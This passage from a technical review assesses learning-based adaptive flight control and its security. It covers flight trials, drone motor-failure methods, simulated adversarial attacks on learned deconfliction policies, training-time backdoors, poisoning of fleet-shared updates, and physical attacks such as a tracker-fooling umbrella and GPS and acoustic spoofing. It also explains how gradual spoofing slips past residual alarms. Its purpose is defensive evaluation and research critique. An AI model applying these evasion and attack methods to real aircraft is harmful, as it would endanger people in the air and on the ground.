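| Method | Axis | Trials | Missed the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Pitch | 7 | 2 |
| Sequential | Roll | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous | Pitch | 3 | 0 |
| Continuous | Roll | 8 | 0 |

### Why two pitch trials went wrong

The two pitch failures were the second and fourth of five trials on the same day, at similar speeds and heights. The other three met the specification. In both failures the estimates in G had the wrong sign. Lowering the trailing edge of the elevator pushes an aircraft's nose down, but the learned model predicted that it would push the nose up.

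A simplified example shows why the sign matters more than the size. Suppose the error x changes according to x′ = gu, where u is the command and the true value of g is −1. The controller has an estimate ĝ and applies u = −2x/ĝ, which gives

x′ = −2(g/ĝ)x

If ĝ is −2, twice the true size, the error still shrinks toward zero, but more slowly. If ĝ is +1, the error grows more than sevenfold every second because each correction pushes the wrong way.

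Konatala and colleagues report that the controller first moved the elevator in the wrong direction and that the aircraft entered an abnormal flight condition. The wrong model also made P faulty. XᵀPX represents a cost and should be positive, but the faulty P no longer guaranteed this. If a controller assigns a negative cost to some errors, it can steer towards them.

The team suspects sensor noise and delays. The model ran 1,000 times a second, so real changes between steps were tiny, and noise can easily hide them. If the pitch rate rises by one degree per second over a full second, it rises by only 0.001 degrees per second in each step. The sensor readings were also out of sync. The gyroscope reading was about 15 milliseconds old, while the surface position was less than one millisecond old and refreshed only 100 times a second.

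Freezing the estimates may also have been risky because they depended so heavily on recent data. The nominal forgetting factor for pitch is 0.99593, which at 1,000 steps a second halves the weight of old data every 0.17 seconds. The estimates at the end of a 20-second phase therefore depend almost entirely on the last second, and a burst of noise in that second could have fixed a wrong sign for the rest of the trial. This is an inference from the published settings, but it fits the alternation of good and bad trials, and Konatala and colleagues name the moment of freezing as a key choice.

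They suggest running the model more slowly or penalising estimates with an impossible sign. The second remedy would slightly weaken the claim that the controller needs no knowledge of the aircraft, but it seems worthwhile because engineers know for certain which way moving the elevator pitches the aircraft.

### Comparing sequential and continuous learning

If the two methods were equally reliable, all five failures would fall among the ten sequential trials only about one time in eighty. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the groups also differed in timing. The team ran every continuous trial after all the sequential ones, when it had already corrected several problems.

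The three roll failures show how much those problems mattered. The first two used a test signal that holds the aileron one way for three units of time, the other way for two, and then one unit each way. Aileron deflection controls how fast the aircraft rolls, and these deflections do not cancel, so one unit of roll is left over. The Citation also drifts slowly away from wings-level flight by itself, and it had left level flight before the controller finished learning.

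For the third attempt, the team used a symmetrical signal and shortened the learning phases. The aircraft stayed level during the first phase, but the controller froze its parameters before they had settled. Continuous learning did not require the parameters to settle by a fixed time, and it used the better test signal from the start. Sequential learning might also have worked with the symmetrical signal and a longer training phase, but the team did not fly that combination.

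In pitch, sequential learning failed in two of seven trials and continuous learning in none of three. If the methods were equally reliable, chance would produce that split of failures nearly half the time. A fair comparison would alternate the methods on the same day with the same settings. There is still good reason to expect continuous learning to do better, because it can replace a bad estimate. Konatala and colleagues found that the estimates of G remained erratic in the continuous trials, but the controller still flew the aircraft.

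### Changing the aircraft while it learns

In five of the August trials, the team compared the aircraft in its normal configuration with the same aircraft with its landing gear down or its flaps at 15 or 40 degrees. The pilots made each change and settled the aircraft before they engaged the controller. All five trials met the specification, although the response oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees. The learned matrix P differed most between the normal configuration and the one with 40-degree flaps, which suggests that the controller had adjusted to the configuration.

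These trials tested whether the controller could learn an altered aircraft from the beginning. The controller has a harder task when the aircraft has just lost part of its tail, because it must keep the aircraft under control while its old estimates are wrong. A third campaign, in December 2023, tested this case. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 further trials, all in roll. The configuration stayed the same throughout nine of them, and all nine met the specification.

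In the other six, the configuration changed while the controller was learning. The controller handled a landing gear change once and a change to 15-degree flaps three times, but it missed the specification in both trials where the flaps went out to 40 degrees and back. It had managed 40-degree flaps in August, and did so again in December, when they were already out before it engaged. The problem therefore seems to be the movement of the flaps during learning, though the paper gives no cause. The paper marks the requirement to adapt to different configurations as met, and illustrates this with one of the 15-degree trials. That conclusion is too generous, because the controller failed both trials of the largest change.

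The tests left out much of what an emergency involves. The controller handled one axis at a time, and a computer generated its commands, so no pilot could adapt alongside it as the F-15 pilots had. The team did not introduce a jammed surface or an engine failure, and did not check turbulence, overshoot or handling qualities.

No one fed the controller false data either. Konatala and colleagues suggest that it would tolerate some sensor faults and fail only if a sensor stopped working completely, but this is too strong. Because the model uses changes in the measurements, a constant offset disappears from F and G, but it remains in the tracking error. If the roll gyroscope reads one degree per second too high, a controller commanded to hold a zero roll rate will roll the aircraft the other way at about one degree per second. After a minute the aircraft could be banked at 60 degrees. The tested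 controller received no command for the bank angle, so nothing in it would correct the error. A spoofed gyroscope signal would have the same effect.

### Drones that lose a motor

Researchers can cut a motor on a small drone in flight, which they wouldn't do on a crewed aircraft. Drones have also provided flight results for L1 control, the fast-adapting design whose benefits specialists dispute, though good tracking alone does not settle that dispute. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) reports that L1 control has produced good results on multirotors, including inside a controller that plans a short distance ahead. The paper attributes these results to the simplicity of such controllers, which don't use a complicated formula for the unknown force.

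Neural-Fly learns in two stages. A neural network first learns from earlier flights how the air pushes on the drone, and its parameters then stay fixed. In flight, the controller adjusts only a small set of weights that combine the network's outputs. This works well in wind, but a dead motor changes the drone in a way that the training flights did not include.

O'Connell, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, extended the method to find the failed motor without a sensor on it. The controller compares the drone's measured acceleration with the prediction for a healthy drone. It explains the difference, or residual, as

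residual = B(η − 1)u + φa

where u lists the commands to the motors and B describes what each motor contributes to thrust and turning. The number η is each motor's effectiveness, from 1 for a healthy motor to 0 for a dead one. The first term is therefore the thrust that has gone missing. In the second term, φ is the output of the network and a is the set of adjustable weights, and together they represent the force of the air.

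The drone had eight motors, but at any instant its motion gives only four useful readings, which are total thrust and turning about three axes. Many combinations of weak motors would fit these readings equally well, so the method adds a penalty equal to the sum of the motors' fractional losses of thrust. If it summed the squares instead, the penalty would be 1 for one dead motor but only 0.25 for four motors that had each lost a quarter of their thrust, so the estimate would tend to spread a fault across several motors. With a plain sum, the penalty is 1 in both cases. This favours solutions with few faulty motors, which is appropriate because a complete failure of one motor is more common than mild failures of several.

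Once the method has found the failed motor, it recalculates how the remaining seven should share the work. Persistent excitation matters here too, so the method still sends commands to the failed motor, because a motor that receives no command provides no information about whether it works.

The team tested the method on a 9.4-kilogram drone flying a rectangular course at 7.5 metres per second, with software that cut a motor on command. The network had trained on ten minutes of manual flight with no failures. The method identified the failed motor and redistributed the work in 0.66 seconds. When an outer motor failed, the average position error was 48% lower than with the standard autopilot. Neural-Fly without the fault estimate did 74% worse than the standard autopilot, because it treated the missing thrust as wind.

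The average peak errors in the drone's attitude after an outer motor failed tell a less flattering story:

| Controller | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autopilot | 8.4° | 8.1° | 12.9° |
| Neural-Fly alone | 9.9° | 9.5° | 15.7° |
| Neural-Fly with fault estimate | 7.5° | 7.4° | 7.0° |
| Direct sensing of the failed motor | 3.6° | 3.4° | 1.9° |

Each figure is an average over only four failures. The new method clearly helped in yaw, but its advantage in roll and pitch was small. Direct sensing did much better on all three axes because it didn't require the drone to move the wrong way first.

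Soon-Jo Chung, who leads the group, argues in Caltech's account of the work that an aircraft with nine rotors would need more than nine fault sensors, which would add weight and could themselves fail. But the test drone's motor controllers already reported on their motors, and the team used those reports to check the estimates it made from the aircraft's motion. Using both sources would make sense because they are unlikely to fail in the same way, and a disagreement between them could reveal a faulty sensor or a false signal.

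More recent work shows that a quadrotor can avoid obstacles after losing one of its four rotors, without learning in flight. The loss can make the drone spin rapidly and vibrate, which makes obstacles hard to avoid. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a drone that detects the failure, then plans its path and motor commands with an explicit model of its own motion, including how its motors respond, rather than adapting a learned policy. It flew autonomously with a failed rotor through cluttered rooms and unknown forests, a first according to the paper. This may be the better approach for a complete rotor failure, which engineers can foresee and describe in equations.

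### What flight clearance required

None of these teams had a proof that covered the whole aircraft, so they limited what a failure could do. NASA planned to test the F-15 software on a ground bench and then fly it only in a restricted range of conditions. At Caltech, the learning ran on a separate computer, so a slow calculation could not delay the autopilot's stabilising loops. The separation protected less against wrong results, because the learning computer could still change how the autopilot divided its commands among the motors.

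The Citation team has described its clearance in the most detail. Konatala and colleagues wrote 15 requirements for the controller and checked 11 of them. Engineers could not confidently calculate the usual stability margins for a controller that keeps changing. They used a program to search for the combination of errors in the aircraft model that gave the worst tracking, then retuned the controller for that case. Most of these errors were no larger than 10%, so the search covered ordinary uncertainty about a healthy aircraft rather than serious damage.

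The team next converted the controller into flight code and tested it on the real aircraft on the ground. The code had to finish each step within a millisecond, so the engineers streamlined the learning calculations. They also checked that the control surfaces moved in the right direction. This check could not prevent the reversed elevator commands, because the controller learned the wrong sign later, in the air. The team had also planned to test the flight computer with a simulated aircraft, but it did not have the aircraft model in a compatible form.

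The engineers flight-tested the controller one part at a time. At first it only estimated F and G and had no control over the aircraft. After studying those data on the ground, the engineers added the training phase on another flight, and then tested the whole controller. During the trials, they could engage, disengage or reset the controller from one laptop, while a second displayed the controller's predictions beside the actual measurements so that they could intervene if the two diverged. Runtime assurance would give this job to an automatic monitor.

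Altitude was also a safeguard. Every trial took place at 2,000 metres or more, so the aircraft had room to recover when the elevator commands reversed. Pilots were on board, and the controller could move only the surfaces for one axis. An air taxi that starts to learn after a failure just above a rooftop would have little height in which to recover, and perhaps no pilot.

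## Simulated attacks on learned flight and traffic policies

Researchers attack policies in simulators, where a collision harms nobody and they can repeat the same flight with and without interference. Most of these attacks feed the policy adversarial inputs. None of the flight tests included an attacker.

### Why a deliberate change does more than noise

Suppose a policy's output is a weighted sum of n inputs, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and every input shifts up or down by 0.02. Each shift changes the output by 0.01. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the shifts so that they all move the output in the same direction, for a total change of 0.01n. Random shifts mostly cancel and typically move the output by only about 0.01√n.

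| Inputs | Deliberate shifts | Random shifts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 36 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 32 |
| 307,200 (a 640 by 480 grey image) | 3,072 | 5.5 | 554 |

The totals in the lower rows are unrealistically large, because networks with many inputs usually have smaller weights. The ratio doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, but it falls if a few inputs account for most of the total weight. For small enough changes to its inputs, a neural network behaves like a weighted sum, with its gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input) in place of the weights.

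Testing with random noise is therefore a very poor way to predict how a network that reads camera images will respond to an attack. Noise tests are more useful for a policy that reads ten flight states, such as positions and speeds, because noise about three times as large as a deliberate change typically has a similar effect. An attacker also needs larger changes to do harm through so few inputs, and larger changes are more likely to conflict with readings from other instruments. However, the attacker has only ten numbers to alter.

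### Attacks at the critical moment

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) simulated an aircraft that chooses its own speed and heading while up to 25 others fly fixed routes across its path. Its policy receives 20 numbers describing the three nearest aircraft and the aircraft's own motion and destination. One network scores nine possible manoeuvres for progress, a second scores them for safety, and the policy rejects any manoeuvre whose safety score is too low. The aircraft collided in 2.0% of 500 simulated flights across ten routes, compared with 11.8% for a single-network policy with the same inputs.

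The attacker knows both networks and can change every input by up to 0.03. Wang and colleagues do not convert this figure into metres or knots, so it is unclear how large a sensor error the attack would need.

The attacker also chooses when to act. In open airspace, all nine manoeuvres have similar safety scores, so misleading the policy achieves little. Close to another aircraft, the best manoeuvre scores much higher than the worst, so the attacker waits until the gap between these scores is large. Wang and colleagues raised the collision rate as much by attacking a quarter of the time steps in this way as by attacking all of them, though they plot the collision rates under attack without listing the values. An alarm that counts suspicious readings would count far fewer during a timed attack.

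A second attack targeted the progress network and was meant only to delay the aircraft. It also raised the collision rate, because the aircraft spent longer in traffic.

Wang and colleagues tested four policies, and only the safest became clearly worse under the timed attack. They explain that the attacker could use this policy's accurate scores to choose exactly when to strike. They tested no defence, but recommend that designers hide the inner workings of such a controller from its users.

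Keeping a drone's policy secret is probably weak protection. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, suggest but do not demonstrate that an attacker could reconstruct the policy from the unencrypted position and velocity reports that aircraft broadcast. However, *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey about road vehicles, lists research on stealing trained policies.

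### Switching among several policies

Panda and Guo simulated a drone that flies to a fixed destination past four moving obstacles. Their attacker knows the policy's network and uses a 50-step search to find a false observation that does as much harm as possible. The search can change each input by up to 2.0 in some tests and 2.5 in others, but the paper gives no unit for these limits. If they are in the same units as the simulator's positions, 2.5 is about a fifth of the length of the drone's route.

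The defence uses five policies. One had ordinary training, and the other four trained with an opponent that contributed 10, 20, 30 or 40% of every command. None of the five performed best at every attack strength, so a switching rule chooses among them. The rule tallies each policy's successes and failures, with old results quickly losing weight, and chooses partly at random while favouring policies with good records. A policy is more likely to be credited with a success if the attack has little effect on its estimate of future reward.

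With switching, the drone completed about 5% more flights without a conflict than with standard adversarial training, which exposes a single policy to attacks as it learns. The gain over another robust method was about 10%. Each result comes from 100 flights, so the 5% difference could easily be due to chance.

Panda and Guo call the system antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack, and offer a proof. They derive a lower bound on the expected reward, argue that this bound rises with time, and conclude that the reward rises too. That does not follow, because the reward can fall while staying above a rising bound. They also state in the theorem that the reward eventually keeps rising at a positive rate, which is impossible for a reward with a maximum.

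The tally compares a policy's estimates for the true observation and the false one. A simulator has both, but a drone under attack has only the false one, so the switching rule has to rely on what it learned from simulated attacks. The attacker in the reported tests also does not try to influence the switching. An attacker who understood the rule might be able to make a weak policy look successful.

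### Training against the attack

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) applied adversarial training to drones that fly fixed routes and keep apart by changing speed. Each drone's policy receives an observation of 36 numbers, six for the drone itself and six for each of up to five neighbours. Every second, with probability R, an attacker replaces the whole observation with a false one.

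The false observation can shift each drone's position by up to 60 metres along each horizontal axis, a limit based on measured satellite-navigation errors among tall buildings. It can also change speeds by 2 metres per second and headings by 5 degrees. Shifting the observed positions of two drones in opposite directions can change the apparent distance between them by 170 metres. The researchers count any approach within 100 metres as a near mid-air collision.

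The attacker computes the false observation from

false observation = S − κ × sign(∇V)

where S is the true observation, κ lists the largest allowed changes and V is a network's estimate of future reward. This is the weighted-sum calculation again, with the gradient ∇V in place of the weights. The formula is exact if V is a weighted sum over the whole range of allowed changes. Otherwise the error depends on how much the gradient varies within that range, and 60 metres is a wide range for traffic that must stay 100 metres apart.

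| Share of observations replaced | Near collisions per simulated episode, ordinary training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 25% | Almost none | Almost none |
| About 35% | Rising steeply | Almost none |
| 95% | About 18 | About 5 |

The improvement is large, but the formula finds the false observation that the network rates worst, which is not necessarily the most dangerous one. It usually makes traffic seem more threatening than it is, which can make a drone brake or speed up needlessly. Making a real conflict look harmless could be more dangerous, but the attacker in this study does not search for observations that do this.

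Zongo and colleagues also added two penalties to the training. The first discourages the policy from choosing differently when it receives the false observation instead of the true one. A policy trained with only this penalty had many near collisions even without an attack. The second keeps the policy close to the original one on true observations. Training with both penalties worked best.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose a false observation moves at most a fraction δ of the policy's probability from some actions to others. In slightly simplified form, the expected loss of future reward is at most

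2Qδ × γR/(1 − γ)

where Q is the largest size the future reward can have and γ is the discount on later rewards. With their γ of 0.99 and R at 35%, this is about 69Qδ. But the future reward always lies between −Q and Q, so no loss can exceed 2Q anyway. The theorem therefore adds information only if δ is below about 3%. The paper does not report whether training achieved this.

During training, the false observations always came from the original, undefended network, and Zongo and colleagues describe no test in which the attacker recalculated them to target the defended policy. They also compared the defended policy only with an undefended one so, as they acknowledge, training with random noise might have worked just as well.

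### Attacks that were not in the training

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) tested whether a drone policy trained against one kind of attack can resist another. They trained the policy against gradient-based attacks of increasing strength, and at each stage kept the errors in its reward predictions close to those of the stage before. They then tested it with false satellite positions, an attack that requires no knowledge of the policy.

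When the false position had a constant offset, 99 to 100% of flights reached their destination within 500 steps, compared with 20 to 24% for the best of the other robust methods. A policy with no defence did better than several of the robust ones, so training against one attack can apparently make a policy more vulnerable to another.

These percentages count arrivals, so a drone that passed too close to an obstacle could still count as a success. The new attack was also not entirely unseen, because Panda and colleagues chose among three versions of their policy by how well each avoided conflicts and supported the choice with a test that used a constant position offset. They left tests on independently trained copies to future work, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from one lucky training run.

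In a second test, the attacker gradually shifted the drone's reported position away from the nearest obstacle by up to 8 metres, making the drone appear to have more room than it did. The shift began only when the drone came near an obstacle. The new policy's median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than that of the best other robust method. Step count measures efficiency, not safety, because a drone can also arrive sooner by taking tighter turns around obstacles.

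Panda and colleagues prove that a new attack causes only a limited loss of performance if the prediction errors it produces resemble those from the last stage of training. Nobody can check this condition before the attack happens. Neither of their simulated attackers had information about the defence.

### Averaging over disturbed inputs

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and smooth its output by running it on several slightly disturbed copies of each observation and combining the outputs. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) applied this method to a policy that advises speed changes. It combined the method with random variation inside the network, which indicates how uncertain the policy is. The two methods significantly improved safety in an air traffic simulator.

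Guo and colleagues designed the method for uncertainty and unfamiliar conditions, not for attacks. In the weighted sum, if an attacker moves the output by 0.10 and the aircraft then averages over many random disturbances, the disturbances cancel but the 0.10 remains. Smoothing does help when the attack depends on an error confined to a narrow range of observations. If the policy gives a wrong answer only within 0.01 of some observation, most copies of the observation spread over 0.05 will fall outside that range, so the wrong answer will have little effect on the average. An attacker who knew about the smoothing would look for wider regions of error.

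### Control when messages do not arrive

Blocking a message requires no knowledge of the policy. The study by Zongo and colleagues assumes that every broadcast arrives on time, but its figures can illustrate what happens when broadcasts stop.

Suppose a neighbouring drone is flying at 20 metres per second when its messages stop. It can change its speed by 2.57 metres per second each second, up to 36 metres per second. After five seconds of silence, it could be 39 metres ahead of where a constant speed would have taken it. After nine seconds, it could be 102 metres ahead, which is more than the near-collision distance.

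A controller can tolerate this by adding the possible error to the distance it keeps, so that the gap widens as the last message gets older. This works even against an attacker who knows about it, because the gap allows for everything the neighbour could do within its speed limits. The attacker can still slow traffic by forcing the drones to spread out. The method fails if the attacker sends false messages instead of blocking true ones, because the controller then does not widen the gap.

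Control researchers have also designed a scheme in which each air taxi in a group calculates how vulnerable its own communication links are, and the group rearranges itself to reduce the risk of collision if an attacker blocks some of those links. The scheme's guarantee is probabilistic and assumes a known limit on how much the attacker can block.

### Interference during training

The attacks described so far alter the inputs to a trained policy. An attacker can also poison the rewards or data during training. Developers train separation policies in simulators because, as Razzaghi and colleagues explain, the possible damage would make real-world training too expensive. The attacker therefore needs access to the simulator, the reward settings or the stored parameters.

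A made-up example shows what such access could achieve. Suppose a drone can slow down, which brings a 1-point penalty for delay, or keep its speed, which carries a 5% chance of a close pass with a 100-point penalty. The average penalty for keeping its speed is 5 points, so training teaches the drone to slow down. If an attacker removes the penalty from a randomly chosen fraction f of the close passes, that average falls to 5(1 − f). The drone learns to keep its speed only when f exceeds 80%. Corruption on that scale would be hard to hide, because the finished policy would fly dangerously in ordinary tests.

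A backdoor is much harder to notice because the attacker corrupts only the training encounters that contain a chosen signal, such as an unusual combination of speeds. The policy learns to keep the aircraft's speed unchanged when the signal is present and behaves normally otherwise. If the signal occurs by chance in one encounter in 100 million, a million random tests have only about a 1% chance of including it. The attacker needs access to the training process and, later, to something that can produce the signal in flight.

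For a fixed network with few inputs, a machine-checked proof would also cover inputs that contain the signal, provided the property being proved rules out the hidden behaviour. This protection holds even if the attacker knew that engineers would do the proof.

An attacker can also exploit learning that is shared across a fleet. Suppose 100 aircraft each send the operator suggested changes to a shared neural network, and the operator applies the average. If the changes are similar in size, each aircraft has about 1% of the influence. If the operator does not limit their size, one aircraft with corrupted software could outweigh the other 99 by sending a very large change, and the next update would spread the result to the whole fleet. The attacker needs control of one aircraft's computer, or the credentials it uses to send updates.

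The operator can use the median suggestion for each parameter instead of the average. As long as fewer than half the aircraft are corrupt, the median stays within the range of suggestions from uncorrupted aircraft. An attacker who knows this can stay within that range and still shift the median slightly in every round. The median also discards useful information. If one aircraft meets severe icing for the first time, its suggestion may differ from the rest as much as a malicious one would, and the fleet will not learn from it.

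### What a simulator leaves out

In these simulations, the attacker usually writes false numbers directly into the policy's inputs. A real attack through a sensor is limited by the physics of that sensor. For example, an attacker using one transmitter to imitate satellite signals cannot freely choose a separate error for each drone in range, as the attacker in the study by Zongo and colleagues can.

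That attacker also chooses again every second, so the reported position can jump 60 metres one second and back the next. A drone at cruising speed covers only 20 metres in a second. A Kalman filter that compared the jump with the accelerometer readings would produce a large residual and could reject the false position. In this respect, the simulation overstates how effective the attack would be.

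A patient attacker could be more effective than the simulated one. With R at 35%, the chance that the next five observations are all false is about 0.5%, so the policy soon receives a true one. Real spoofing can move the reported position slowly and consistently, with no true readings in between. Panda and colleagues tested a gradual 8-metre shift, which is closer to this kind of attack. Zongo and colleagues expect their defence to help less as an attack becomes more persistent.

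The simulations also leave out much of what would happen after an attack began. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the other aircraft hold their speed and heading even when a collision is imminent. Real pilots would try to avoid it, and a separate collision-avoidance system might intervene. A ground operator might notice a drone behaving oddly and order it to land. People can make matters worse too, especially if they rely on the same false positions as the policy.

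The attacker's access is the least realistic part of these simulated attacks. An attacker needs the network, or a good copy of it, to calculate the most harmful input, and probably needs access to the flight computer to deliver that input exactly. Someone with that access could often send false commands to the motors instead. Results for such an attacker are most useful as a worst case. The collision rates describe what happens once an attack is under way, and a simulator cannot be used to estimate how often anyone would manage to start one.

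## Physical experiments with false signals and corrupted memory

An attacker can also target an aircraft through its camera or antenna, without access to the flight computer. Experiments on hardware show how much harm this can do.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. A tracking network draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. This works only if the box encloses the whole person. A 1.8-metre person at 12 metres looks the same size as a 0.6-metre figure at 4 metres, so if the network locks onto the smaller figure instead, the drone flies in to 4 metres to restore the size of the box.

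Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, caused this error with a patterned umbrella that the person opened towards the drone. They tested it on three commercial drones, without knowing how the drones' tracking software worked, and flew each drone ten times:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (counted as a crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 flights | 3 flights | None |
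| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 flights |

The team brought down the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, which can catch a drone at 9 metres, so the attack affected the whole vehicle. The DJI controller's screen showed the box shrinking onto part of the pattern, which supports the explanation. But with only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

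Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 100%, but only on a drone they built themselves, with tracking networks they knew in full. A person carried this drone towards the umbrella until the tracking box regained its original size, so the test left out wind, momentum and the drone's own control system. Only one of the umbrellas designed against known networks fooled the commercial drones.

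Software that checks whether a tracked object behaves plausibly gave little protection. In tests on recorded video, one such check flagged 61% of the basic attacks but only 3% after the researchers tailored the pattern to evade it. Another flagged 52% of the tailored attacks, but it also flagged 66% of ordinary umbrellas, and an operator would probably switch it off because of the false alarms.

An air taxi's landing system would have the same weakness as a system that follows people if it judged height from the apparent size of the pad's markings. If it mistook a marking half the expected size for the real one, it would calculate twice the true height. A radar altimeter would expose the error because it measures height without relying on the size of the markings.

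### A traffic cone that camera and lidar both miss

Adding a second type of sensor helps only if the two sensors fail independently. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) tested this independence on Apollo, Baidu's driving software for cars, which uses one network for camera images and another for lidar. The researchers slightly changed the shape of a traffic cone so that neither network would detect it.

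Researchers tested an altered, 3D-printed cone at 20 positions on a model road, at about one-seventh scale. The software detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the positions and missed the altered cone at 18. The altered shape had to be calculated, because in computer-generated scenes the calculated shape always hid the cone, while random dents of similar size hid it only 8% of the time.

The positions on the model road correspond to 3 to 3.5 metres in front of a real car. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour needs about 5 metres to stop, even when braking hard, so detecting a cone at 3 metres is too late. Failures to detect the cone from further away therefore matter more. In computer-generated scenes, the software missed the cone more than 95% of the time at 5 to 35 metres, but the researchers did not run a full-size test of both sensors.

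Their one test with a real car used only lidar and an earlier object, a 75-centimetre cube. The network detected the altered cube in 1 of 108 lidar frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube. Successive frames from the same drive resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would be. Crashes occurred only in a simulator, where the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

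The results still show that a single cause can make camera and lidar fail together. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists a geometric comparison of camera and lidar among the defences for air taxis. That comparison would not detect the failure when both networks miss the same obstacle. A rule that treated any solid cluster of lidar reflections in the vehicle's path as an obstacle might do better, since the cone still reflects the laser even when the network fails to recognise it. It would also raise more false alarms, which were the reason Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking in Tempe.

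### False positions and false motion

*Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025) summarises other teams' experiments on satellite positioning and motion sensors. It turns the results into models of false signals and recommends that developers use them to test their aircraft in simulation. The report was published by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

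Jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals, is the simplest attack. Drones within roughly 130 metres of a cheap jammer often lose their position. Spoofing gives them a wrong position instead, and ASSURE reports typical offsets of 5 to 20 metres, or a drift of 0.5 to 1 metre per second. ASSURE considers spoofing practical for a moderately skilled attacker but gives no success rate, so its account is better evidence of spoofing's possible effects than of its reliability.

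The small gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure a drone's motion contain moving parts that sound can disturb. Son and colleagues (2015) aimed sound at the gyroscope of a consumer drone, which made the drone tilt by more than 30 degrees and lose control within 12 seconds. Jeong and colleagues (2023) placed a loudspeaker near a drone's accelerometer, and every test ended in a crash. Trippel and colleagues (2017) tested 20 accelerometer models separately from any drone and could deliberately shift the readings of three-quarters of them.

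Even a small shift matters because the navigation software adds up acceleration twice to get position. An undetected error of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.1 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 20 metres after 20 seconds.

Distance is the main limit on these attacks. According to ASSURE, shifting an accelerometer's readings requires a speaker within a few tens of centimetres of the drone. A hovering drone is an easier target for sound than a moving one, which an attacker would have to track. An air taxi probably carries better sensors inside a closed fuselage, so the crash rates of small drones are a poor estimate of its own.

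### Detecting a false signal by its residual

A false measurement usually disagrees with the position that the navigation filter predicted, so it produces a residual. Suppose that in normal flight the residual averages zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and that an alarm sounds when it exceeds 6 metres in either direction. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the alarm behaves as follows:

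| Offset in the residual | Readings that set off the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 1 m | 0.6% |
| 4 m | 16% |

With one reading a second, ordinary noise causes a false alarm about every six minutes. A 1-metre offset shortens the interval between alarms to about two and a half minutes, a change an operator might not notice. Averaging the readings helps because it partly cancels the noise but not the offset. The average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so an alarm set at 0.6 metres would catch the 1-metre offset 98% of the time. But this takes 100 seconds and works only if the readings' errors are independent. Near tall buildings they may not be, because reflected signals can push the measured position the same way for many seconds.

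The filter also shifts its estimate toward the false position. If it corrects the estimate by 20% of each residual, a sudden 4-metre offset leaves an average residual of 3.2 metres at the second reading and 2.6 metres at the third. The alarm has only about a 30% chance of sounding in the first six readings, and by then the estimate has mostly moved to the false position.

A gradual offset is harder still to detect. If the false position drifts by 0.2 metres every second, the average residual settles at 1 metre, where the filter's 20% correction equals the drift. After ten minutes the aircraft's estimate is almost 120 metres wrong, but the alarm rate is still 0.6%. At the drift rates that ASSURE calls typical, the average residual would be 2.5 to 5 metres, and between 4% and 31% of readings would set off the alarm.

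Some false signals leave no unusual residual. Common drone autopilots combine the residuals from several sensors into a single number called chi-squared, which for one sensor is (residual ÷ standard deviation)². ASSURE tested an alarm based on this number in a simulated replay attack. The attacker records a hovering drone's sensor readings and later feeds them back in place of live ones. Because the recorded readings are genuine, the alarm did no better than guessing three seconds into the attack.

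To detect replay attacks, ASSURE proposes a watermark, a small random variation that the flight computer adds to its own motor commands. Recorded readings lack the drone's response to the latest variation, so the alarm can distinguish them from live ones. With a weak watermark, the alarm caught about 70% of the replay attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Raising the watermark's variance tenfold increased the share caught to more than 98%, but stronger watermarks made the drone hold its position less accurately.

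A watermark does not expose an offset that an attacker adds to live readings, because those readings still contain the drone's response to the watermark. But the movements the watermark adds might also give an adaptive controller some persistent excitation.

### When a network learns the false position

A component that has learned from a false signal can stay wrong after the true signal returns, whereas a navigation filter recovers soon afterward. The experiments above were not designed to test in-flight learning, so the following example is a calculation with illustrative numbers.

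Suppose a camera network estimates the aircraft's position as a check on the satellite receiver. To stay accurate, the network learns in flight, correcting itself every second by 2% of the difference between its estimate and the satellite position. An attacker now makes the satellite position drift by 2 centimetres a second. The difference settles at an average of 1 metre, where the 2% correction matches the drift. After half an hour, the satellite position is 36 metres wrong and the camera estimate is about 35 metres wrong. The aircraft has lost its independent check, and the network will remain wrong for some time after the spoofing ends.

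The next table compares three protections. The noise and the 6-metre alarm are the same as before.

| Protection | Average disagreement under a drift of 2 cm per second | What a slower drift could still teach the network in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 1 m | Not needed: the original drift teaches it 35 m |
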